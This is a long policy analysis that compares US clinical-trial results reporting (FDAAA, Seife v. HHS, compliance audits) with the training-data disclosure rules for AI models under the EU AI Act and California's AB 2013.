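The 2007 statute required results for trials of a product that "is approved", but a new drug's main trials end before its approval. Suppose a trial ended in June 2012 and the FDA approved the drug in March 2015. The sponsor owed no results in 2013 because the drug was still unapproved. People later disagreed about whether an approval like this created a duty to report the old trial.

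The Department of Health and Human Services decided that the sponsor of a trial of an unapproved product did not have to report results if the trial's primary completion date fell before the Final Rule took effect in January 2017. The preamble to the rule, as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says this applied "regardless of whether the product studied in that clinical trial is later approved". The exemption therefore covered the trials used to win approval for many of the drugs doctors were by then prescribing.

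Charles Seife, a journalist at New York University, and Peter Lurie, a physician and former FDA official who heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, sued in December 2018. The center's *Transparency advocates win victory for public access to clinical trial data* (2020) describes the suit as an attempt to close a loophole. In February 2020, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled in *Seife v. HHS* that the statute did require these results.

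Courts at that time often deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the judge had to explain why she did not. According to Ropes & Gray's *Federal district court holds clinical trial sponsors must submit more data* (2020), one reason was that the department had put its reading in the preamble instead of the binding text. She also found the statute clear, since "is" refers to the present, and a drug that won approval in 2015 is an approved drug. Courts sometimes also defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, but FDA Law Blog's *Court determines that decades worth of missing data must be published* (2020) explains that this did not apply because the regulation had largely copied the statute's words. *The Lost Decade* adds that the court considered the law's purpose, which was to make researchers disclose their results, favourable or not.

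The government later told responsible parties to submit the missing results as soon as possible, but some of the trials had ended more than a decade earlier. By then investigators had moved, companies had merged, and the people who understood the data might have retired. The FDA could still choose whether to pursue anyone who failed to file.

Drafters of AI laws could avoid a similar dispute by putting transitional rules in the binding text and covering products whose status changes after the starting date. For example, a developer that trained a model in 2024, used it only internally, and released it in 2027 would owe a summary upon release, because the EU deadline depends on when a model reaches the market. A rule based on the training date could have exempted the model permanently.

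### What a central register adds

Sponsors file on one website, ClinicalTrials.gov, which gives each trial an identifier made up of the letters NCT and eight digits. The identifier stays the same even if the sponsor changes the trial's title or sells the drug to another company, so a reader can match a journal article to its registry entry years later.

The trial registry also keeps every version of an entry, with its date. If a sponsor replaces a trial's main outcome in month 18, anyone can see both versions and when the change was made. A company that posts documents on its own website can overwrite them, and readers may never know that an earlier version existed.

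Staff at the National Library of Medicine check that entries are complete and make sense. Responsible parties then have 15 days to correct problems in a registration and 25 days to correct problems in results. This review makes entries easier to read and compare, but staff cannot check the figures against patients' records, because sponsors do not send those to the library. A reviewer would question a table in which patients slept an average of 30 hours a day, but could not tell if the sponsor had entered six hours when the true figure was five.

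The United Kingdom also registers medicine trials on sponsors' behalf. Since 2022 the Health Research Authority, a public body that approves trials, has sent details of newly approved medicine trials to a public registry called ISRCTN. It takes the details from the sponsor's application, so nobody has to fill in a second form or remember a deadline. Regulations in force since 28 April 2026 make registration a legal duty and require a summary of results within a year of the trial's end. Sponsors still have to supply the results, because the application is written before the trial begins.

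### Which AI models the EU covers

The EU requires a public summary from a provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) explains how it interprets each of these terms. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning.

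A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. For many language models, a developer can estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The guidelines work through several real models without naming them. One has only 600 million parameters but used 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^23 operations and puts it above the threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and used 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 and puts it below.

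The law does not cover a system that can only transcribe speech, however much computing power its training used, but it does cover a model below the threshold that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The trial checklist requires no comparable judgement about ability. Two honest developers could disagree about a borderline model, and an outsider would have little information for deciding between them.

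The provider is the organisation that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. The rules also cover companies outside the EU that supply the EU market. Developers of free, open-source models must also provide a summary, although most are exempt from some other paperwork. If a developer clearly rules out use in the EU and a customer builds the model into an EU product anyway, the customer becomes the provider.

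A developer can place a model on the market by offering it as a download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to assess loan applications would probably be covered, even though its customers never used the model directly.

### The EU deadlines

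An AI provider must publish its summary no later than the day its model reaches the EU market, whereas a trial sponsor has a year to prepare its report. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these providers may leave gaps if they cannot find the information or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must state and justify each gap in the summary.

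This is a sensible concession, because a developer that discarded its records in 2023 cannot recreate them, but it also gives a provider some reason not to search thoroughly. Readers can at least see an admitted gap, whereas readers of ClinicalTrials.gov could see no such gap for the trials the department exempted before *Seife*.

An amending law postponed parts of the AI Act in 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), but the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,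 Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

The extra time for older models may also cover later versions of them. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they apply the 2027 deadline to that whole lifecycle. A developer that released a model in July 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026 could therefore argue that the new version was still the old model and needed no summary until August 2027. The template weighs against this argument because it requires the date on which each version reached the EU market. The AI Office would do well to settle the question before the deadline, because developers with the longest-running model families have the most to gain from the argument.

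A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if its changes are significant. The guidelines suggest treating changes as significant if they took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original training used, it uses a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. A company that becomes a provider this way needs to summarize only the data it added. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present.

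### California's dates and exemptions

California's AB 2013 has no computing threshold. It covers any generative AI system or service released on or after 1 January 2022 that a developer makes publicly available to Californians, free or paid. Developers had to post documentation for existing systems by 1 January 2026, and must now post it before each new release or substantial modification.

California's *Civil Code section 3110* defines a substantial modification as a new version or update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Someone who substantially modifies another company's system also counts as a developer. In *AB 2013*, Perkins Coie interprets the 2022 cutoff as covering modifications too, so a 2021 chatbot would come under the law if its developer had substantially updated it since the cutoff.

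Developers of older systems get less help than in Europe, because the law has no provision for records that no longer exist. It is also unclear whether a developer that released a system in 2022 and withdrew it in 2024 had to document it, because the law refers both to a fixed date and to making a system available after that date. Regulators might reasonably ignore a withdrawn product, but an author who wants to know whether its developer copied her book might disagree.

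The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or the operation of aircraft in national airspace. It also exempts national security, military or defence systems available only to a federal entity. Its definition of "members of the public" excludes a hospital's medical staff and certain affiliates of the developer, so a company that makes a system only for its own subsidiary might have nothing to post.

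### Where AI developers file

The EU has no central register of training-data summaries. Each provider posts its own summary on its official website and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model. California also requires developers to use their own websites. Outsiders have no official list of the summaries that should exist, and published summaries can be hard to find.

The EU template reproduces some features of a trial entry. It has fields for the names of the model versions the summary covers, the date of the last update, and links to earlier versions. But the provider chooses the names and maintains the links. If a website redesign breaks the links, no public archive holds the earlier text.

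The European Commission could adapt the British approach to trial registration for AI models with "systemic risk". A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold for this category, which the AI Act presumes it does if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. This can happen before training ends. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. The Commission could give each model a permanent number when it receives the notification and attach the training-data summary later, so that everyone could see which summaries were missing. This would not work for smaller models, because their providers do not have to notify anyone.

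Some members of the US Congress have proposed using the Copyright Office as a central register. Adam Schiff's Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 would have required developers to send the office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before release. The bill expired with that Congress. In February 2026 Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act in the Senate, which would require a similar notice, create a public database and cover models already in use. The TRAIN Act would instead let copyright holders subpoena a developer's training records. Federal law does not yet require developers to file any such notice.

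A filing of this kind would be more useful to authors than most of the EU summary if it listed works. It would be less useful to auditors, who also care about uncopyrighted text, personal data and synthetic data.

### A worked example

Suppose a US company trains a base model with 100 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is well above the EU threshold for a general-purpose model and below the threshold for systemic risk. In March 2026 the company offers the model to the public in Europe and California.

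The company releases two variants that spring. One is a compressed version that stores the same parameters less precisely and uses no new data. The other is a coding version trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code. In July the company releases a version fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens of tax guidance to answer tax questions. It also has a separate model that only its own programmers use.

| Model | EU public summary | California documentation |
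|---|---|---|
| Base model | Full summary by the release date | Required before release |
| Compressed variant | Can share the base model's summary, which must name it | Required if performance or function changes materially |
| Coding variant | A summary of the added code with a link to the base summary, or an update of the base summary | Required before release |
| Tax fine-tune | As for the coding variant | Required if performance or function changes materially, as it probably does |
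| Internal model | None if its use is purely internal and affects nobody's rights; disputed if it poses systemic risk | None |

The company's choice between separate summaries and an update affects when it must file as well as how many documents it files. The European Commission requires updates every six months, or sooner if new data requires a "materially significant" change to the summary, but it sets no numerical threshold for such a change. The tax guidance is less than 0.01% of the tokens in the original training, so the company might decide that it can wait for the six-month update.

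The result changes if an outside tax-software firm does the same fine-tuning. The firm would use about 6 × 10^20 operations, or one part in 11,000 of the original training. That is far short of a third, so it would owe no EU summary. Under California's law, it would probably have to document its own tax data, but readers would have to find the base developer's page to learn about the other 11 trillion tokens.

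The internal model is harder to classify. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. So if the programmers' model had taken 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the company would appear to have to provide a summary for it, even though it has never offered the model to anyone.

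But a recital is part of a law's preamble and cannot override the articles that follow. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that the relevant article mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service, so a company could argue that internal use triggers no duty. The US health department likewise relied on a preamble for its view of old trials, and lost in court. EU courts give recitals more weight when interpreting a law, but a legislature that wants to cover powerful internal models should do so in an article.

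The exemption for internal models, like the one for Phase I trials, keeps early work out of public view. The authorities may still know about that work. A sponsor normally needs the FDA's permission before it first gives a new drug to people in the US, and an AI company must notify the European Commission of a model with systemic risk if the act applies to it.

However, a Phase I trial is small, and a drug that does well in it must usually go through larger trials that the law does cover. An internal AI model can be the largest its developer has trained, and the developer can use it for years without releasing it. Authors whose books were used to train it have the same complaint as they would about a public model. The Phase I precedent therefore supports exempting small experimental models better than it supports exempting all internal models.

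If the company uses the internal model to generate training data for its public models, the synthetic-data fields in the public models' EU summaries would reveal something about the internal model, even if the company didn't have to file a summary for it.

### What counts as one model

The comparison with trials has a second serious limit. A trial has a protocol, a first participant and a last measurement, so people can usually agree on how many trials took place and when the results were due. Some trials are less clear-cut, such as platform trials, which add and drop treatments for years under one protocol, but these are exceptions, and each still has a permanent number and a dated record of its changes.

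AI developers continually retrain, compress, merge and rename their models. A chatbot can keep its name while the company replaces the model behind it, or it can send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another. Under the EU rules, the company in the worked example could publish one summary and keep updating it, or publish three separate ones. A researcher who found a single document might therefore record either full compliance or a compliance rate of one in three.

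The EU guidelines state that it is difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original provider's later work never creates a new model, and that the test of one third of the computing power applies only to other companies. Two firms that train the same base model on the same new data can therefore have different duties if one of them made the original.

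Computing power is also a doubtful measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that institutions have quickly altered what a model can do by fine-tuning it with fairly little data and far less than a third of the original computing power. The European Commission could reply that a summary is about data, and that modifications using a lot of computing power generally use a lot of data too. This is true on average, but it does not help a novelist if an outside company used her 20 books to imitate her style, because they would come to only about 2 million tokens.

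California avoids this problem by treating every material change as a new event. However, the developer is the first to judge which changes are material, and outsiders cannot easily tell which ones are. A company that updates its service every week could produce 50 nearly identical documents a year, or quietly edit a single one.

A register could combine the two approaches. Each large pretraining run would receive a permanent number, and each later release would be listed under it as a dated version, with its added data and links to any other models used to make it. Large runs are easier to count than products because they are expensive and fairly rare, and developers already have to estimate the computing power they use. An outside company that fine-tuned the model would file a short entry under the same number. The register would still need a minimum size for fine-tuning that must be reported,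 so that hobbyists would not have to file, but any minimum would leave out some small datasets that matter a great deal to some people.

Even this would not give a model that learns continuously from new data an equivalent of the primary completion date. Company accounts are a better guide here. A company has no natural end either, so the law sets a date each year and requires a report on the company's position on that date. The EU's six-month updates already work somewhat like this. They would be easier to check if they fell on fixed calendar dates and if providers had to file even when nothing had changed, because a missing report would then always mean that a provider had failed to file.

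## Measuring how far trial sponsors complied, and what reporting changed

Auditors measure compliance by dividing the number of reports sponsors filed by the number they owed. Anyone can count the filed reports in a public registry, but the number owed depends on which trials the law covers, and most disputes over compliance with FDAAA have been about that number.

### How the count works

Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 trials whose results were due. Sponsors reported 400 on time and 250 late, and never reported the other 350. The on-time rate is 400/1,000, or 40%, and the ever-reported rate is 650/1,000, or 65%. A critic who says that sponsors broke the law in 60% of trials and a defender who says that results are available for about two-thirds of them would both be right.

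Suppose the law never covered 100 of the 350 trials with no reported results. The auditor should have counted 900 trials, so the on-time rate becomes 400/900, or 44%, and the ever-reported rate becomes 650/900, or 72%. Such mistakes usually make sponsors look worse than they are, because sponsors often don't report results when the law doesn't require it. Unregistered trials have the opposite effect, since an auditor working from the registry cannot count them.

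The ever-reported rate also depends on how long the auditor waits. If the 250 late reports arrive evenly over the two years after the deadline, the rate is 40% on the day after the deadline, 52.5% a year later and 65% after two years, while the on-time rate stays at 40%. The ever-reported rate will tend to be higher in audits of old trials than in audits of recent ones, even if sponsors' diligence has not changed.

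Sponsors can leave many trials unreported without breaking the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results in October 2020, all more than 395 days past their primary completion dates. According to a tracking tool, FDAAA required results for four of them. The tool did not yet reflect the *Seife* ruling on older trials, so the true number of breaches was probably higher, though still far below 1,468.

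### The audits before the Final Rule

Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012), in *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, searched the registry in January 2011 for trials that had ended in 2009. They kept the 1,465 trials of drugs, devices and biological products that were past Phase I and had a US site. At the time, only trials of approved products had to report results, so they looked up the drugs in an FDA database and classed 738 trials as due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 163 of these, or 22%. The trials had ended one to two years before the search, so this figure is better read as the share that had reported by the search date than as the share that reported on time.

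A registry entry might give a drug's generic name without showing whether the trial used a form that the FDA had approved. Prayle and his co-authors counted such trials as due to report results. When they kept only the 347 trials that named every drug by brand, the rate rose to 28%. They had no data on sponsors that had applied for exemptions.

Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the FDA demanding an explanation. *FDA disagrees with BMJ study that found clinical trials were not being reported* (Hawkes, 2012) reports that the agency disputed the figures. An FDA official replied that the audit included some trials that had ended before the law took effect and some that were exempt, such as trials with no comparison group. The objection was reasonable, but more than half of the 738 trials would have to be excluded to raise the reporting rate from 22% to even 50%.

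Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015) counted many more trials in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*. With advice from the National Library of Medicine, they wrote an algorithm to find trials that were "highly likely" to fall under the law. It found 13,327 that ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors reported results for 13.4% of them within 12 months of the trial ending and for 38.3% by late September 2013. By then, sponsors had had between 13 months and more than five years to report, depending on when the trial ended.

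Anderson and her co-authors also reviewed a sample of the trials more closely and estimated that 45% of the industry-funded trials did not have to report results, compared with 6% of those funded by NIH and 9% of those with other government or academic funding. "Highly likely" was therefore somewhat too strong a label for the industry trials, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

In December 2015, the health news site STAT named institutions that had failed to report results, which these academic audits had not done. *Storygram* (2017), from The Open Notebook, reprints the investigation with annotations. STAT journalist Charles Piller and his colleague Natalia Bronshtein examined about 9,000 trials from 98 universities, companies and nonprofits that had each been involved in at least 20. Academic institutions reported late or not at all 90% of the time, and companies 74%. Only two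 organisations, Eli Lilly and AbbVie, met the deadline more than half the time. Stanford had posted results for 26 of the 82 trials whose results were due, four of them on time.

Piller spent weeks cleaning the data before he could rank sponsors, because some had misspelled their own names in the registry and large drug companies had filed under hundreds of subsidiaries. Some of the companies he named disputed the count. Biogen, which reported results late or not at all for 97% of its trials, replied that the law did not cover many of them and that it had requested extensions for others. STAT answered that it had already left out exempt trials and those NIH listed as having applied for extensions.

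STAT repeated the analysis two years later with about 18,700 trials. Major research universities had reported 58% of their due results by September 2015 and 77% by September 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The 58% includes late reports, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that academic institutions missed the deadline 90% of the time. Part of the increase to 77% could have come from universities clearing a backlog of old trials, which would be useful to doctors but wouldn't show that new results were arriving sooner.

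### The audits since the Final Rule

The Final Rule made the count easier, because sponsors now had to enter most of the facts that determine coverage. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre applied the rule's criteria to the whole registry in September 2019. Of 316,342 trials, 4,209 had results due under the rule. The researchers left out 666 trials with certificates allowing a delay, and any trial whose coverage depended on FDA application details that the registry keeps confidential.

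Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials on time (40.9%) and another 964 late, for a total of 63.8%. The remaining 1,523 (36.2%) had no reported results. Much of the lateness was fairly short. The median delay from primary completion to submission was 424 days, or 59 days past the deadline, so a deadline two months later would have raised the on-time rate from 41% to about 50%.

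Piller's investigation in *Science* (2020) used data from the same Oxford team's tracking website. It covered 4,768 trials and found violations in more than 55% of them. Of 184 sponsors with at least five due trials, 30 had never met a deadline. Piller's data date from nine days after those of DeVito and his co-authors but include 559 more trials. That is far more than could have fallen due in nine days, so the two counts must have used somewhat different inclusion rules.

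An FDA official had told an industry conference that the agency would not accept outsiders' lists of violators, because judging a sponsor's compliance required nonpublic information. *Science* replied that the law allows only a few exemptions based on such information, and that its analysis did not flag the very few trials that qualified. The FDA could have settled the matter by publishing its own list.

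The HHS Office of Inspector General, a government watchdog with access to internal records, examined a smaller set of 72 NIH-funded trials in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results…* (2022). It describes these as all the NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers submitted results on time for 35 trials (49%), late for 12 (17%), and not at all for 25 (35%). NIH requires results from all the trials it funds, including some that FDAAA does not cover, so the audit measured compliance with NIH policy as well as the law.

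Findings from newer studies are mixed. In January 2025, Mughal and colleagues compared reporting before and after the Final Rule. The share of trials reported within 12 months rose from 8.3% to 23.2%, and the share reported within 36 months rose from 40.8% to 49.2%, according to SRA International's *Optimizing ClinicalTrials.gov Processes for Research Administrators* (2026). George Tidmarsh, a co-author of the study and then head of the FDA's drug centre, noted in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that reporting had improved particularly for NIH-funded studies.

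*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. The registry had results for 46% of them, but researchers had released results for 81% within five years by some route, including journal articles and conference posters. The study included trials that are not subject to the law, so the 54% without registry results are not all violations.

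The most recent figure comes from an internal analysis by the FDA (2026), which found that 29.6% of studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting requirement, and past their deadline, had no results submitted. The other 70.4% is the share with results submitted at any time, including late, so it does not show how many sponsors met the deadline. The FDA announced the figure after writing to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Some of those trials may have had results still in the library's quality review, so the 3,000 is not a count of trials with missing results.

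### Why the figures do not make a trend

| Count | Trials counted | On time | Ever reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues | 738 that ended in 2009 | Not measured separately | 22% after one to two years |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 that ended from 2008 to August 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% after one to five years or more |
| STAT's first count | About 9,000 from 98 institutions, 2008 to 2015 | 10% academic, 26% industry | No overall figure |
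| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General | 72 NIH-funded trials due in 2019 or 2020 | 49% | 65% |
| FDA | Trials "highly likely" to be covered and past their deadline | No figure | 70.4% |

The rise from 22% to 70% in the last column is misleading as a measure of progress. The early audits included many trials that did not have to report, as DeVito and his co-authors point out, and this lowered their rates. The audits also waited different lengths of time before checking for results, and the inspector general looked only at NIH-funded trials. Adding the 2025 study would make the on-time column just as misleading, since the rate would go from 13% to 41% and then down to 23%.

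Yale researchers found that 66% of 4,347 trials at 51 academic centres had results in either a journal or a registry, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Study* (2016). That rate is well above what other auditors were finding at the time, but it counts journal articles, which do not satisfy the law. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (2025) found registry results within three years for only 7% of 316 completed studies, though many of those were observational studies, which the law does not cover.

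Repeating one method is a better way to detect change. DeVito and his co-authors counted monthly from March 2018 to September 2019 and found that the on-time rate had stopped rising by July 2018. Together with STAT's repeat count and the before-and-after study, this suggests that reporting improved a good deal during the 2010s and that the on-time rate then levelled off well short of full compliance. The FDA's 29.6% cannot show whether reporting has improved since, because the agency has not published the same calculation for earlier years.

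### Which sponsors complied

Drug companies have done better than universities in nearly every count, as the next table shows, although many campaigners for the law expected companies to be the worst offenders. The funding breakdown for the 2015 audit comes from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines*.

| Count and measure | Industry | Universities and other non-industry | NIH |
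|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, on time | 17% | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Anderson and colleagues, ever | 41.5% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| STAT's first count, on time | 26% | 10% | About 25% for its own scientists |

Excluding trials that weren't required to report results would widen industry's lead over universities. If 45% of the industry-funded trials in the 2015 audit weren't required to report, and none of those did, industry's on-time rate would rise from 17% to 31% and its ever-reported rate from 41.5% to 75%. Correcting the universities' count would raise their on-time rate only from 5.7% to 6.3%. These corrected rates are upper limits, because some sponsors post results that the law doesn't require.

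DeVito and his co-authors adjusted for the trials' phase, location and other characteristics, and found that the odds of on-time reporting were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. For example, if a university reported one trial on time for every two it missed (33%), a company with three times those odds would report three for every two it missed (60%). US government agencies had the lowest on-time rate of any group, 31.4%, though they sponsored only 194 of the trials.

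Sponsors' experience with the registry mattered even more. The odds of ever reporting results were about 17 times as high for the quarter of trials whose sponsors had the most registry entries as for the quarter whose sponsors had the fewest. A large drug company files often enough to have a routine, while a hospital department may have to learn the system for a single trial.

But overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Since companies report the easy cases promptly, they may have been withholding results they disliked. Or the overdue industry trials may have come disproportionately from small firms that had run out of money.

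### The European register

The same pattern appears in the European Union, where the rules make compliance easier to measure. All trials on the EU Clinical Trials Register, except most Phase I trials, had to post results within 12 months of completion, so an auditor doesn't have to work out where a company made a drug or whether the FDA had approved it. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due had posted them. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1% of their trials, and non-commercial sponsors for only 11.0%.

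The European register had a different weakness: missing completion dates. Of 11,531 trials that every participating country listed as completed or terminated, 3,392 had none. Goldacre and his co-authors left these out because nobody could calculate when their results were due. Of 3,270 undated trials that otherwise qualified, only 22% had results. About 90% of comparable trials with dates had passed their deadline. If the same was true of the undated ones, including them would lower the overall rate from 49.5% to about 42%.

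A sponsor could thus drop out of the compliance figures by leaving a field blank. The US system handles this better in principle, since sponsors are legally responsible for their registry data and are judged on what they entered. The EU's template for AI training data has a field for the date each model version reached the market. An auditor will need that date to decide whether a summary was late, so a regulator would be wise to treat a blank field as a failure to file.

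### Why results go missing

When FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced the 2026 figure, he accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". In FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, lawyers who advise sponsors accept that some may be hiding bad results, but attribute most failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about whose job it was to report. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists and nobody is clearly responsible for its trial. These lawyers are not neutral, but surveys of institutions support a good part of their view.

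Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, surveyed US academic organisations just before they had to comply with the Final Rule. Although the law had been in force for nine years, only 43% of the 366 that answered had a policy on registering trials, and 35% had one on reporting results. Large organisations were more likely to answer, so the true shares may have been lower. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, repeated the survey in 2023 and found that institutions were giving registration and reporting more attention and resources.

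NIH estimated that posting a trial's results took 40 hours on average. Eli Lilly had seven full-time employees doing this work, while a Stanford official told STAT that many of its faculty couldn't manage the process and had no money for extra staff. Fagan calculates that a freelance medical writer would charge $2,400 to $3,200 for those 40 hours. This is a trivial amount for a company with a drug to sell, but a university researcher may face the bill after the grant has run out and the staff have left. He therefore thinks inertia explains most failures to report small academic trials, and he associates concealment with valuable late-stage trials.

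Some researchers also did not think the registry mattered. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had waited to post results until its journal articles were ready, which could take years. In 2009 a cancer research network in Indiana stopped a trial of Avastin in 18 people with advanced breast cancer after the drug failed to help them and caused serious harm. The lead investigator blamed a shortage of staff for the missing results and told STAT she had never heard of anyone using ClinicalTrials.gov to look at results. The data appeared in a journal in 2013, two years after the FDA had withdrawn its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, so doctors did not have them during the debate over that use of the drug.

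Institutions that decided to fix the problem often did so quickly. Memorial Sloan Kettering, Duke and Johns Hopkins had poor reporting records in 2017, but *Science* found that they complied in nearly all their trials under the new rule. Johns Hopkins had hired staff to track deadlines and asked senior executives to press reluctant investigators. In 2024 the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership that works with the FDA, published *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting*, based on interviews and a survey of the people responsible for filing. As Tidmarsh notes, it recommended that institutions manage reporting centrally.

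Reminders may help too, though the evidence is thin. The inspector general found that NIH began reminding its own scientists about six months before a deadline, but contacted outside grant recipients only after they had missed it. NIH's own scientists reported 20 of 36 trials on time, and outside researchers reported 15 of 36. This difference could easily be due to chance. The inspector general also blamed NIH for continuing to fund researchers who had not reported earlier trials.

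These audits record only whether results are missing, so none of them can show how much of the non-reporting is deliberate. Researchers could test Makary's accusation by obtaining the results of overdue trials and checking whether they were less favourable than those reported on time. If the lawyers are right, the two sets of results should be about equally favourable after adjusting for the size and type of sponsor.

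### What reporting changed

The clearest benefit is that doctors and researchers can now read results that no journal has published. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* examined 12,240 cancer trials and found results for 7,425. The results of 2,807 trials, 23% of the total, appeared only on ClinicalTrials.gov. Another 2,674 had results only in journals, and 1,944 had results in both places. A reviewer who searched only the journals would have missed more than a third of the trials with results.

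A trial's registry entry can be useful even when its results have been published in a journal. STAT cites a 2013 comparison of 202 published trials with their registry entries, in which the entries were far more complete than the articles, especially on adverse events. A journal article has limited space and its authors choose what to emphasise, whereas the registry requires the same tables from everyone.

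Cancer researchers also began reporting results faster. The share of trials with results in the registry or a journal within 24 months rose from 5.1% for those completed in or before 2007 to 39.1% for those completed in 2017. The new duty is an obvious explanation, but journals had also begun to require registration, and funders and campaigners were pressing for openness. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these influences.

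The same difficulty affects studies of publication bias. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, for example, found that journals published negative trials of newer antidepressants as negative more often than those of older ones. Two scorecards of large drug companies also suggest improvement. According to Stanford Law School, the companies had fully disclosed the Phase II and III trials of 50% of new drugs in the 2015 edition and 67% in the 2017 edition. Because such studies start from the FDA's list of trials, they can detect trials that were never registered. But they cover only approved drugs, and each scorecard covers different drugs.

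Comparing trials that had to report with trials that did not can partly separate the law's effect from other causes. Prayle and his co-authors found that sponsors had posted results for 22% of the trials they classed as due but only 10% of trials that did not yet have to report. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials* compares trials completed before the law, later trials that were exempt, and later trials that were covered. If reporting had improved only because of a general change in attitudes, it should have improved for the exempt trials as well.

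However, exempt trials differ from covered ones in ways that could affect reporting. They are more often early studies or tests of unapproved drugs, and companies have more reason to withhold those results. A better test would compare trials of unapproved products that finished in the months just before the Final Rule took effect on 18 January 2017 with those that finished in the months just after. The two groups should be similar apart from the new reporting duty, unless sponsors hurried to finish before it began.

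Registration may have reduced the share of trials that report a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin studied large trials of heart treatments funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published between 1970 and 1999, 57% found a benefit, compared with 8% of those published between 2000 and 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *New medical research reporting requirements may lead to fewer positive outcomes* (2015). ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. If researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data, having to name it in advance would prevent many false successes.

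The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others. Treatment of heart disease improved greatly over those decades, so a new drug in 2005 had to improve on much better care than a new drug in 1975 did. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. The study has only one group of trials on each side of a single date, so its results cannot separate these explanations. Even if registration does explain the fall, the study is evidence for naming outcomes in advance rather than for posting results, because the duty to post results did not begin until 2008.

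The COMPare project checked articles in leading journals against the trials' plans and found that researchers still routinely changed the outcomes they had named in advance. The journals' editors and reviewers could have looked up the original outcomes before accepting the articles. COMPare had no comparison group from before registration, so it cannot show whether these changes had become less common.

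## Measuring how far AI developers have complied

Auditors of clinical trials could start from a registry that listed most of the trials. The EU has no such registry for AI models, so anyone auditing the public summaries has to search company websites for them and then work out which are missing. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have done most of this work, with funding from Mozilla. Nobody seems to have attempted a similar count for California's law.

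### The first search

The EU duty began on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. Google's Gemini 3 followed in November and Mistral's third generation of models in early December. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the think tank Open Future looked at what the three companies had published about these models' training data. OpenAI had written one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. Google and Mistral had written a little more. None of the three named a dataset or a website, or said how much data it had used. All three had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which committed them to publishing the summary.

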